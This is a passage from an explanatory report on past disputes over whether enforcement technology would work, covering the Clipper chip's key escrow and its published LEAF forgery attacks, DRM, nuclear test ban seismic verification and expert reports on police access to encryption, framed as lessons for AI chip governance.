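# Past disputes over whether enforcement technology would work, and what they show for AI governance: the Clipper chip, digital rights management and nuclear test ban verification

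## What were the three disputes, and how can a feasibility claim be judged afterwards?

Enforcement technology is equipment or software that makes people keep a rule or reveals that they have broken it. A chip can give police access to encrypted phone calls, a DVD player can refuse to copy a disc, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test that a treaty forbids. Whoever proposes such a system has to argue in advance that it will work, and opponents usually reply that it will not. Both sides are making a feasibility claim, which is a statement that a technology will or will not do a stated job against a stated opponent, for a stated time and at a stated cost.

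Three older disputes centred on whether enforcement technology would work: those over the Clipper chip, digital rights management and verification of a nuclear test ban. People who study AI governance cite these disputes because they must make similar judgements about controls built into AI chips, with little direct experience to go on. For example, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats Clipper as a warning about lost trust abroad. It does so while discussing the Chip Security Act, a bill of May 2025 that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

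### The three disputes

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that would encrypt telephone calls and still let the police listen in. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented it as a voluntary programme that would serve both privacy and law enforcement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. The scheme used key escrow, in which somebody keeps a copy of an encryption key, or the means to recover it, for government use. Each chip had its own key, and two separate databases would each hold one part of a copy. With every encrypted call the chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), from which officials holding both parts of the chip's key could recover the key to that call.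 Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) recalls that engineers asked why criminals would use a cipher that the government had announced it could read, how anyone would protect the databases, and why industry would buy special chips just as ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt. On the day of the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also objected that nobody can trust an algorithm that outsiders may not test. An email digest, PRIVACY Forum's *Special Issue on "Clipper" Encryption System* (1993), carried EFF's analysis the next day. The administration went ahead in February 1994. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), over 50,000 people answered a petition against the chip. By EFF's later account, the proposal was dead by 1996.

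Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what the owner of a device can do with the films, music, books or games on it. The entertainment industry wanted it because digital files can be copied perfectly and sent anywhere over the internet. Publishers therefore sold encrypted works that players would decrypt only under the publisher's rules, as film studios did for DVDs with the Content Scrambling System (CSS). Bruce Schneier (2001), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*, an issue of his computer security newsletter, called the industry "doomed to fail". He argued that a safe that stops 99.9% of burglars is a good safe, because a burglar skilled enough to open it will rarely come along. But copy protection with the same record is nearly worthless, because the one hacker in a thousand who defeats it can write the method into a program that everybody else can download. Security engineers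 call this a class break, a defeat that works on every device of the same kind. Four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, came to a similar view in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, which assumed that some users will overcome any copy protection, so that every popular work leaks.

The nuclear dispute is much older. By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had led to calls for a ban, but the United States would not accept one without a way to catch violators. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the Geneva conference in the summer of 1958 at which experts from East and West planned a worldwide network of control posts. Underground tests gave them the most trouble, because only seismic waves escape from a well-buried explosion and the experts had measurements from only one, an American test named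 Rainier. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that they still agreed that a workable control system was "technically feasible". Edward Teller, a physicist and promoter of nuclear weapons, thought they had ignored deliberate cheating. Comparing it to liquor smuggling, he said that "the bootlegger has a great advantage". The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 does, and it relies on a sensor network called the International Monitoring System (IMS). The US Senate debated the CTBT in October 1999 and declined to ratify it. Opponents again said that cheats would escape detection, and the seismologist Lynn Sykes (2000) answered them point by point in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*.

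### Keys, hidden secrets and the size of explosions

An encryption key is a number that a cipher uses to scramble a message and to recover it. A key of N bits has 2^N possible values, so each added bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all, a method called exhaustive search. The standard American cipher of 1993, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had 56-bit keys. Skipjack's 80-bit keys had 2^24, or nearly 17 million, times as many possible values. Key escrow gives officials a copy of the key, so they do not need to search for it. It is one form of exceptional access, which means any built-in way for authorised officials to read encrypted data.

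Clipper and DRM both depended on secrets stored in hardware that someone else owned. A DVD player must contain the decryption key to show the film, and Schneier called this the Achilles' heel of all content protection based on encryption. Designers respond with tamper-resistant hardware, which is designed to withstand interference. Tamper-evident hardware only shows that interference took place. The test ban negotiators faced a similar problem. Western experts pointed out that if the suspected country staffed the seismic stations, its technicians could switch a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake.

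The yield of a nuclear explosion is its energy, in tons or kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and Rainier 1.7. A distant seismometer cannot measure yield directly. It records ground motion, from which seismologists calculate a magnitude on a logarithmic scale; the usual one for this work is body-wave magnitude (mb), taken from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Getting from magnitude back to yield requires a formula, and in 1959 the two sides fitted different ones to the same American tests. With Y as the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, they were:

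- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y

An event of magnitude 4 corresponds to a blast of about 2.2 kilotons by the American formula and half a kiloton by the Soviet one. The gap mattered because small earthquakes are common, and each one as strong as a test was a possible false alarm. Barth reports an American estimate of some 25,000 earthquakes a year above the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion; the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. Seismologists therefore distinguish a network's detection threshold, the smallest event it can reliably detect, from its identification threshold, the smallest event whose cause can be reliably identified.

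### The five parts of a feasibility claim

In July 1993, five outside cryptographers gave a good example of a well-stated claim, after the government had let them examine the secret Skipjack cipher. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) asked how long Skipjack would withstand exhaustive search. They assumed that the opponent knew the algorithm and that the cost of processing power halves every eighteen months. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, and each extra bit adds a year and a half, so it would take 36 years (24 × 1.5) for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES. They also estimated that a speculative machine with 1.2 billion one-dollar chips might try every key in a year. They limited their conclusion to the cipher and left the escrow system for a later report.

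That claim names a job, an opponent, a threshold of success, a time and a cost, so anyone can check it. The thirty-six years end in 2029. By contrast, the computer scientist Dan Wallach wrote in *Copy protection technology is doomed* (2001) that people determined to get around copy protection "always will". He may well be right, but his claim is very hard to disprove, because one successful copy, at any date and at any expense, is enough to confirm it.

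People arguing over whether a technology works most often misunderstand each other about the job it is meant to do. The White House wanted Clipper to protect calls from eavesdroppers and to preserve wiretaps. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Congress that key escrow was "first and foremost" a way to secure the government's own unclassified information. The chip could secure calls without preserving wiretaps. Blaze regarded the cipher as strong, so the claim that Clipper kept eavesdroppers out was sound as far as the cipher was concerned. The claim that it kept calls open to the police was false, because he found that a user could attach a bogus LEAF that the receiving chip would accept.

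Whether copy protection works depends largely on who is trying to break it. Schneier's essay *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* argues that almost any countermeasure works against an ordinary customer, but none works against a skilled attacker who controls the computer. A publisher who says "this will stop copying" is therefore right about most customers, but the few who can break the protection can give their tools to the rest. Schneier estimated roughly that a player running as ordinary software would last weeks, and that one with decryption in secure hardware might last a few years against professionals. Even a complete break need not ruin the business. Biddle and colleagues observed that the program that defeated CSS, the encryption on DVDs, spread around the world, even on T-shirts, yet DVD sales still exceeded the industry's highest expectations.

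Whether a test ban could be verified depended on how small an explosion the monitors had to identify, and so did the size of the network required. At Geneva the Western delegates estimated that existing seismic stations could detect and identify 90% of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more. To reach 90% at five kilotons, the head of the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land-based control posts, each with about ten seismic stations. Two American physicists estimated that 90% at one kiloton would require about 650 stations, which the Soviet side would not accept. So in 1958 the claim "we can monitor a test ban" was true at 20 kilotons, but false at one kiloton without a network that nobody had built. No seismological finding can settle which threshold is good enough, a question that Richards and Zavales call ultimately political. In the Senate debate of 1999, Sykes and James Woolsey,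 a former director of the CIA, could both be right because they applied different thresholds. Sykes defended the official American goal of identifying tests of a few kilotons, while Woolsey objected that nobody could verify a limit of zero.

Enforcement can become easier over time as well as harder. In 1963 most people believed that seismology could not support a ban on underground tests, but according to Richards and Zavales, it had reached the capability the United States wanted by the late 1960s. A claim in 1963 that seismology was inadequate therefore needed a date, because it would stop being true within the decade.

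A technically sound system can still fail because it costs too much. The White House promised that key escrow would give Americans something "more secure, more convenient, and less expensive" than the encryption then readily available. But AT&T's Clipper telephone device sold for over $1,000, while software could encrypt at almost no extra cost per copy. Blaze concludes that the market would never have accepted a special chip, even one without technical flaws.

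### Four verdicts

Once the parts are separate, a claim made decades ago can receive one of four verdicts:

- Held: the technology did the job its sponsors wanted, against the opponent they had in mind, to the threshold, time and cost they gave.
- Failed: it fell short on at least one of those parts.
- Held within stated limits: it did the job only over a narrower range, such as larger explosions, less skilled attackers or a shorter period, and the person making the claim had named that range beforehand.
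- Never tested: nobody built the system, or no serious opponent ever took it on.

The same verdicts apply to critics, whose predictions of failure hold if the system failed in the way they described. The word "stated" matters most in the third verdict, because a claim should be judged as it was first made. A seismologist's claim to be able to identify tests of a few kilotons holds if those tests are identified. If a publisher promises to stop copying and later explains that the aim was only to slow it down, the publisher has changed the claim, and the original one failed.

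Several claims in these disputes were never tested. No government built the global network that the Geneva experts designed. The opposing claim was that a country could hide a nuclear test by decoupling it, which means muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity, but Sykes knew of no country that had tried this in a cavity mined out of salt or hard rock. AT&T was the only company to bring out a full product based on Clipper, so the key databases never became the enormous target that critics feared. Their warning about theft is reasonable but untested. The chip's failure does not prove every objection to it, so each objection has to be judged separately.

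A correct forecast also does not show that the forecaster had good reasons. The Geneva experts extrapolated from one small explosion. Barth found that when more data arrived in 1959, the scientists split by nationality over instruments, statistics and theory, with the Soviet delegation optimistic about detection and the American one stressing the difficulties. Each position suited the delegation's own government. The critics of Clipper and of DRM were not independent of each other. In *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, Godwin thanks an informal expert group on copy protection that included Blaze, Schneier and Steven Bellovin. Blaze and Bellovin had questioned the NSA about key escrow when they were colleagues at Bell Laboratories. If the critics turn out to have been right in both disputes, that is partly because some of the same people made both forecasts.

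## Did the Clipper chip work as its designers said?

In February 1994 NIST adopted the Clipper design as a voluntary federal standard for encrypting sensitive but unclassified telephone traffic. In its notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST wrote that Skipjack, the secret cipher, had no known weaknesses and no trap doors, meaning hidden shortcuts for whoever designed it. It added that keeping the cipher secret "assures" that nobody could build a device that used Skipjack but blocked police access. The claim about the cipher has held up well, but the claim about access was in doubt within about two months.

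### How the keys fitted together

At the start of each encrypted call, the two telephones agreed on an 80-bit session key for that call and used it to scramble and unscramble the speech. AT&T's device used a public-key method, in which each side sends the other a number that an eavesdropper may see, and both then compute the same secret.

To give officials access to that session key through the LEAF, each chip permanently held a 32-bit identifier, which served as its serial number, and an 80-bit unit key that belonged to that chip alone. It also held an 80-bit family key, which was the same in every chip. It built the LEAF as follows:

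1. The chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, which gave 80 bits.
2. It added its 32-bit identifier and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data so that a receiver can detect changes. That made 128 bits.
3. It encrypted all 128 bits with the family key and sent the result with the call.

*Key Escrowing Today*, an official account from September 1994, describes how the government split the unit keys. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who had reviewed Skipjack for the government, wrote it with Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme at NIST. For each chip, a computer generated a random 80-bit number, which became one component of the key. It then compared that number with the unit key bit by bit, writing a 1 where the two differed and a 0 where they matched, and the result became the other component. Anybody with both components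 could rebuild the unit key by comparing them in the same way. One component alone revealed nothing about the key, because every possible unit key remained equally likely. NIST kept one set of components and a division of the Treasury kept the other, on floppy disks in double-locked safes.

Police with a wiretap order would record the call and its LEAF, then use the family key to uncover the chip's identifier. They would send the identifier and a certificate of their legal authority to both agencies. Officers from the agencies would bring the two key components to a special computer, which would rebuild the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and then decrypt the call. The planners wanted an automated version to do all this within two hours of a valid request. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. As of September 1994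 the agencies had not released a single operational key component, so their safeguards remained untested.

### Why a forged field could pass

The arrangement depended on users sending the LEAF, so the designers built the chip not to decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF that passed a check. The receiving chip removed the outer layer of encryption with the family key, recomputed the checksum and compared it with the one in the LEAF. This was the only test it could perform. It could not decrypt the session key inside the LEAF because it did not have the sender's unit key, and it could not tell whether the identifier belonged to a real chip.

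Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, was able to examine this check because the NSA was unexpectedly helpful. Blaze recalls that NSA staff briefed the laboratory, invited him to their headquarters and gave him samples of Tessera, a plug-in card for encrypting email and files on a computer. The card's chip, Capstone, did everything Clipper did and more. Unlike the AT&T telephone, the card also let a program send data directly to the chip and read the result. The NSA agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

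Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reported that the obvious ways to get past the card's LEAF check failed. When he flipped any one bit of a valid 128-bit LEAF, the card rejected it. It also rejected a genuine LEAF from an earlier session key. He could not corrupt the encrypted session key while leaving the checksum intact, because encryption under the family key, which he did not have, mixed all 128 bits together.

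He could still guess, however. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If someone submits a random string of 128 bits, the chip decrypts it with the family key into another string that is random for practical purposes, and the checksum in it will be right once in 65,536 tries. The sender can test each guess on his own card before transmitting anything. Blaze's equipment, a prototype card attached to a Sun workstation, took about 38 milliseconds per guess, so the average search would take:

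65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The work can also be split among several cards, and Blaze expected 60 of them to produce a result in under 45 seconds. Some accounts give an earlier figure of 28 minutes for a single card, which Steven Bellovin (1994) derived in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* from 2^15 tries at 50 milliseconds each. That number of tries is half of 65,536, which would be the right average for someone working through a list of 65,536 entries with exactly one correct entry. Random guesses need the full 65,536 tries on average, and Blaze used that number in his final version.

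The receiving chip accepts a forged LEAF, but police who remove the outer layer find a random identifier and a random string where the session key should be, so they cannot decrypt the message. Blaze built a working program for storing encrypted files that searched for a forged LEAF in the background. It took 30 to 50 minutes longer to encrypt a file than the approved version, and otherwise worked exactly like it. He credited Ken Shirriff with pointing out the weakness on an internet newsgroup on 27 January 1994, about two weeks before NIST published the standard.

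Two users who were both willing to cheat did not need to search. The sender could leave out the LEAF, and the receiver could have his own card generate a new one and feed it back to the card. The card would then start decrypting from the wrong initial value, but in a widely used mode of encryption this garbles only the first eight bytes. The sender could fill those bytes with meaningless data, and the actual message would arrive intact.

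### Was the government's reply right?

The *New York Times* put Blaze's draft on its front page, and the government answered on 2 June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST pointed out that Blaze's methods did not expose anybody's messages and were too slow for telephone calls, as Blaze himself had written. It added that anyone who wanted to escape a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. NIST concluded that the "basic design objective" had been met.

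NIST then issued a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. According to NIST, the designers had understood this kind of attack from the start. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, because an error on a noisy line could stop the equipment from working, and had accepted one only if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 of those bits and the identifier took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had originally planned a 25-bit identifier, but decided that it would not leave enough numbers for several manufacturers. With a 25-bit identifier, the checksum could have had 23 bits, and a forgery on Blaze's card would have taken 128 times as long, or nearly four days.

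The reply was largely right about forgery in telephone calls. A caller could not start searching for a forged LEAF before the call, because the two devices agreed on the session key only when the call began. Denning and Smid add that the AT&T telephone gave its user no way to test guesses and timed out if a valid LEAF did not arrive quickly. They also expected production versions of the Tessera card to count failed attempts and to pause or lock up after too many.

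The defence is weaker for data. An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch, in *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), that Blaze's findings applied only to proposed extensions of the government standard, not to the standard itself. But NIST had written the standard to cover fax and computer data sent over telephone lines as well as voice, and a 42-minute delay matters much less to an email than to a conversation. The spokesman also said that Clipper itself had not been through this type of testing.

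NIST's point about simpler alternatives holds for two conspirators, who can both buy equipment without escrow, but not for someone cheating alone. An unescrowed telephone can make private calls only to people who have a compatible one, and a second layer of encryption also needs cooperation at the other end. A forged LEAF works with any honest user of the system, who need not know about it. This advantage would have grown as escrowed devices became common, which was the government's hope for Clipper. Blaze also expected that one skilled person could write a software patch that others could install with little skill, as they already did with patches for copy-protected programs.

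The point about alternatives also weakens the government's case. If people who are determined to avoid a wiretap will buy something else, the access mechanism reaches only those who are careless or don't know about it. Careless criminals are common, so such wiretaps might still have been useful. But when a commenter told NIST in 1993 that criminals were unlikely to use the standard, NIST answered only that the administration wanted to encourage widespread use of escrowed devices. Too few people bought Clipper equipment for anyone to find out which criminals would have used it.

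Blaze's attack did not disprove NIST's statement of February 1994 if the statement is taken literally, because he made the escrow feature useless in a device that had it rather than building a device without it. But the statement was meant to assure people that nobody could use Skipjack while shutting out the police, and in that sense it failed. The narrower claim, that forging a LEAF would take too long for a telephone call, held against Blaze's method. NIST spelled out this limit only after his draft had appeared, so it does not justify the original claim.

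Blaze found a repair for the forgery that would have only minor side effects. The chip could leave 16 bits of the encrypted session key out of the LEAF and use the space for a 32-bit checksum. The police would then find the missing bits by trying all 65,536 combinations, which he thought would add a few seconds to their work. A forger with one of his cards would need about five years. The other repairs he considered had worse side effects. Making the chip take two seconds over each LEAF would slow a forger by a factor of about 50, but it would delay every legitimate call. If the chip locked up after repeated failures, an attacker could disable someone else's device by sending it bad data.

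### Attacks that a longer checksum would not stop

In 1995, the cryptographers Yair Frankel of Sandia National Laboratories and Moti Yung of IBM showed that the Clipper chip's problems went beyond its 16-bit checksum. For *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, they experimented with two real Clipper chips, of the type used in the AT&T telephone, on a circuit board built at GTE's laboratories. Their attack, called squeezing, reuses a genuine Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) from another person's chip.

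Suppose an honest user, Alice, has an encrypted session with a cheat named Bob. Bob now has the session key, Alice's LEAF and the matching initial value. He wants to send his own message with her LEAF attached. He cannot choose the initial value when his chip encrypts, but he can load hers when it decrypts. In the mode these chips used, the chip produces a stream of bits from the key and the initial value, and combines that stream with the message. So Bob sets his chip to decrypt, loads Alice's values and feeds in only zeros, which makes the chip output the stream itself. He combines the stream with his message outside the chip, attaches Alice's LEAF and sends the result. Frankel and Yung confirmed on their board that a chip would decrypt such a transmission.

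Police who intercept Bob's message will find Alice's identifier in it and will have to ask the escrow agencies for her unit key. The key will let them read the message, but it belongs to someone who may have no part in the investigation. A LEAF therefore does not prove which chip encrypted a message. Frankel and Yung noted that the FBI's own requirements called on agents to verify that an intercepted line belonged to the person named in the court order. They also worried that a criminal could use the LEAF to construct an alibi by making his chip appear to have been in use somewhere else.

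In a second version, which they called self-squeezing, both parties cheat. The two users derive a second key from their session key with a one-way function, which is practically impossible to reverse. Each chip makes a LEAF for the derived key, and the users send these while encrypting their conversation with the original key. Each user then replaces the incoming LEAF with one his own chip made for the original key, so that the chip will decrypt the conversation. The LEAF that the police intercept has a genuine identifier and a correct checksum. They can obtain the unit key and use it to recover the derived key, but decrypting the call with that key produces only noise.

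This method needs no search and runs in real time. A longer checksum would not stop it, nor would a counter of failed attempts, because no attempt fails. Users do need access to the data going into and out of the chip, which is harder to get when sealed hardware also handles the key exchange. Where they have that access, the method undermines NIST's defence that the access mechanism was safe for telephony. Blaze had already identified the underlying difficulty, which is that the police take no active part in the call and so can do little to protect their own access once users have the equipment.

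These attacks all used the chip's ordinary connections, and none broke into the chip itself. Blaze, Frankel and Yung therefore had no reason to test NIST's clearly stated estimate that the tamper-resistant casing would hold out for one to four years against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million.

### The secret cipher

Skipjack attracted at least as much suspicion as the escrow scheme. When NIST invited comments on the proposed standard in 1993, 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to a cipher they could not examine. Some believed that it had flaws, and one believed that the NSA had left itself a back door. These claims were about the strength of the mathematics, and their truth did not depend on whether the LEAF worked.

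The review by five outside experts in July 1993 gave the public limited evidence about the cipher. Brickell and colleagues met the designers for three days in June, worked separately for some weeks, and met again for three days to draft their report. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of people at the agency had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The reviewers also ran some of their own tests on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, with help from its staff. They found that the cipher's output looked random and showed no correlation with the key. They also found no shortcut through differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between two messages spread through a cipher.

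Most of this evidence came from the organisation under suspicion, so there was fair reason to doubt it. But the reviewers also concluded that Skipjack's strength against code-breakers did not depend on keeping it secret. If they were right, publishing the cipher would not make it easier to break, and outsiders could one day check that prediction.

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. In *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) date their first analysis to the following day. Within about a week they could break a version missing three of the cipher's 320 small operations, using a personal computer for a few seconds. The attack does not work on the full cipher.

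Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) published the strongest result in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, first presented in 1999. Skipjack scrambles each 64-bit block of data in 32 rounds. The cryptographers looked for differences between two messages that can never lead to certain other differences after 24 rounds, whatever the key. An attacker can then work backwards from pairs of encrypted messages with trial keys. Any key that produces the impossible difference must be wrong. After eliminating enough keys this way, the attacker tries the remaining ones.

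This attack takes about 2^78 steps against 31 rounds, compared with 2^80 for trying every key, so it is about four times faster. It also needs at least 2^34 messages chosen by the attacker, about 17 billion, and 2^64 bits of memory, which is more than two million terabytes. Against all 32 rounds, eliminating the wrong keys takes longer than trying every key.

A margin of one round is thin, and a designer today would want a wider one. Still, some of the world's best cryptographers had the complete design and a strong incentive to embarrass the NSA, and in seven years they found neither a shortcut through the full cipher nor a trap door. The reviewers' claim that there was no significant risk of a shortcut has therefore held. The critics were right that outsiders could not check Skipjack, and this remained true for five years, but no evidence has since emerged to support their suspicions about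 what a check would reveal.

Skipjack later went out of use because its key had become too short. *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (NIST, 2015) noted that the cipher was no longer approved for protecting sensitive government information. In *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, Schneier (2016) saw nothing sinister in the decision, since faster computers had made an 80-bit key and a 64-bit block inadequate. Government agencies thus stopped relying on Skipjack well before the 36 years in the reviewers' estimate had passed. The estimate concerned the cost of breaking the cipher, so this does not refute it, but it suggests that a prudent user needs to stop using a cipher earlier than such a calculation implies.

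### One telephone

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box without escrow that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. According to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023), AT&T offered it to business executives at $1,295. The government feared that criminals would buy it. The NSA hurriedly drew up the escrow scheme, and officials persuaded AT&T to switch to the new chip by promising to buy a large number of the devices. A February 1993 government briefing published by EPIC lists a planned purchase of 9,000 units at about $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES version when the White House announced Clipper.

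The escrow chip added little to the price of the telephone. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* puts the initial cost of a programmed chip at $26, and the briefing quoted about $1,000 for the device with either cipher. Some customers may have decided not to buy one because they distrusted the escrow agencies, and others because they had no use for a $1,000 telephone attachment, with or without escrow. Blaze, who obtained a pair for research, found that he seldom had a sensitive call to make. The commercial failure is therefore poor evidence of how many people objected to escrow itself.

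The Clipper chip's record is good evidence against the government's hope that escrowed encryption would spread voluntarily. The government relied mainly on export rules to encourage adoption. Companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and they could get one more easily for escrowed products. Even so, no other company brought out a full product.

Officials tried again for several years under the name "key recovery". *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the general idea. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed the export rules and dropped key recovery. People now cite Clipper mainly as a cautionary tale, as the chip maker Nvidia has done in arguing against built-in controls on AI chips. The Clipper standard was not withdrawn until 19 October 2015. The proposal to adopt it had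 drawn comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all opposed. When NIST asked for comments on withdrawing it, one industry organisation replied, and it supported withdrawal.

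## What did expert reports say about building police access into encryption?

The Clipper chip was only one design, so its failure did not prove that a better one would fail too. Between 1996 and 2018, experts published four major reports on whether the police could have exceptional access to encrypted data without exposing it to everybody else. People often cite these reports as showing that access is "not feasible", which can mean three different things:

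- Secure access is impossible: no design, however good, could let the police in and keep everyone else out.
- Access adds risk and cost: a system with it is less safe and more expensive than the same system without it.
- Nobody has shown a design that works at scale, although somebody may do so in future.

One working system would disprove the claim that such a system is impossible. The claim that nobody has shown a design may have been true when it was made, but it would then be out of date. The claim that police access adds risk and cost could still be true, though an added risk can be worth accepting. Many people sensibly leave a spare key with a neighbour, even though it makes their house slightly less secure.

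### The 1996 committee wanted a trial

Congress ordered the first study in November 1993, seven months after the White House announced Clipper. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The departments that oversee the NSA and NIST paid for the work. The committee's sixteen members included a retired NSA official, public-key cryptography co-inventor Martin Hellman, and software developer Ray Ozzie, who returned to the subject two decades later. Thirteen members had security clearances and heard classified briefings. They concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without secret information. This weakened officials' common reply that critics would agree with the government if they knew what it knew.

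The committee decided that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that no law should ban any form of it within the United States. But it did not call key escrow infeasible. As the National Research Council put it, aggressive promotion of escrow was "not appropriate at this time". The committee gave four reasons:

- Nobody had experience of running escrow on a large scale.
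- The criminals with the most to hide would find ways around it.
- Imposing one solution could hold back new information services.
- Nobody knew how the market would respond, which the committee considered the most important reason.

It recommended that the government try escrow for its own communications first and build up a record of how it worked.

The committee also accepted access on some terms. It proposed letting approved companies abroad buy stronger American encryption quickly if they promised to hand over decrypted data in response to a lawful request. According to the National Research Council, these companies could choose their own escrow agents, including an internal department. Access would have depended on the user's cooperation, whereas Clipper was meant to allow it without the user's knowledge.

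The trial would have given direct evidence about whether escrow could work at scale. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, the last of the four reports, noted in 2018 that nobody had ever carried it out. Because the government did not run the trial, the lack of a working example is weaker evidence that escrow is difficult than it seems.

### The 1997 group examined the requirements

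The second report had no official sponsor. In January 1997 a group met at Sun Microsystems in California to study the government's new plans for "key recovery", and that May Abelson and ten other cryptographers and computer scientists published the findings. The co-authors included Blaze, Bellovin and Schneier, as well as Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern public-key methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, coordinated the work.

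The group analysed the government's requirements rather than testing a particular design. The government wanted access to nearly all encrypted data, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of a request. A new design could therefore escape the criticism only if it also relaxed those requirements. But without an actual system to study, the group could not measure failure rates or costs. It warned of costs of "potentially many billions of dollars" but showed no calculation, and it acknowledged that nobody had yet described a workable economic model.

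Its main conclusion was that building such an infrastructure securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". The word "current" limits this claim to 1997. In a new preface to the report, reissued a year later, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption*, wrote that small recovery systems are not difficult to build and that many organisations already had them, but that it was difficult to make sure a very large one never leaked. The group did not claim that secure access was impossible, only that access would add substantial risk and cost and that nobody knew how to build it securely at scale.

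The experts also complained in the preface that critics had misrepresented the report, for example by saying that it called key recovery impractical. But the critics had some excuse, because Davidson (1997) wrote in *The Risks of Key Recovery*, CDT's own announcement of the report, that the experts had found the government's plan "Risky and Impractical".

### The 2015 group used stronger words

By 2014 many phones and messaging services encrypted data by default, with keys that only their users held. James Comey, the director of the FBI, said investigators with a court order often could not read the evidence. David Cameron, the British prime minister, said the government should be able to read any form of communication in extreme cases. The 1997 group reunited, with four more authors and support from an internet policy programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

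Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, called the new proposals "unworkable in practice" and said that they would do more damage than they would have in the 1990s, because society now depended far more on networks. The group had taken no position on any law in 1997, but it now told legislators to reject any return to the policies of the 1990s unless somebody produced a concrete technical proposal.

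"Unworkable" is a strong word for plans that did not yet exist in any detail. The group complained that the requirements were vague and that Comey's speech was the nearest thing to a specification. In 1997 it could cite published rules, such as the two-hour deadline, but in 2015 it had to work out what the police probably wanted before it could show what would go wrong. Its analysis is a good reason to demand a specification, but does not show that every possible specification would fail.

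The group's account of the earlier debate had also become more sweeping. In 1997 it wrote that "most" key recovery proposals had turned out to have weaknesses, but in 2015 it recalled that "all" openly proposed schemes it knew of had had major flaws.

The group made a fair point about the government's forecasts. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible, and perhaps none. That did not happen, and the group argued that police surveillance had become much more effective since then. But the failed forecast is weak evidence about the situation in 2015, because encryption of ordinary messages and stored data became widespread only in the decade before the National Academies' 2018 report.

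### Three technical arguments

The group's most precise argument concerns the loss of forward secrecy. In an older encryption method, the sender encrypts each message with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's long-term public key. An escrow scheme can add a second copy of the message key, encrypted for the escrow agent. This is simple, but anyone who steals a long-term private key can read every recorded message that depended on it.

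With forward secrecy, the two devices agree on a new key for each session and destroy it afterwards. They use their long-term keys only to prove who they are. A thief who breaks in today can read messages sent from now until somebody discovers the break-in, but not earlier ones. Escrow conflicts with forward secrecy because it must preserve a way to decrypt messages after the users have destroyed their keys. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy.

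This is the closest any of the four reports came to proving something impossible, but it rules out only having both properties at once. It does not show that a thief will get the escrow agent's key. The group noted that if the police want to be able to look back over one year, one year's data is exposed, so an agent that regularly destroyed old keys would put less data at risk. The argument also covers only communications, not data stored on a device. A phone has to be able to decrypt its own photographs next year, so its owner cannot destroy the key after each use.

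Many modern systems use a single key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an official who obtains the key can forge messages as well as read them. Designers could go back to separate keys, but the group estimated that this would double the computing work and create new opportunities for mistakes.
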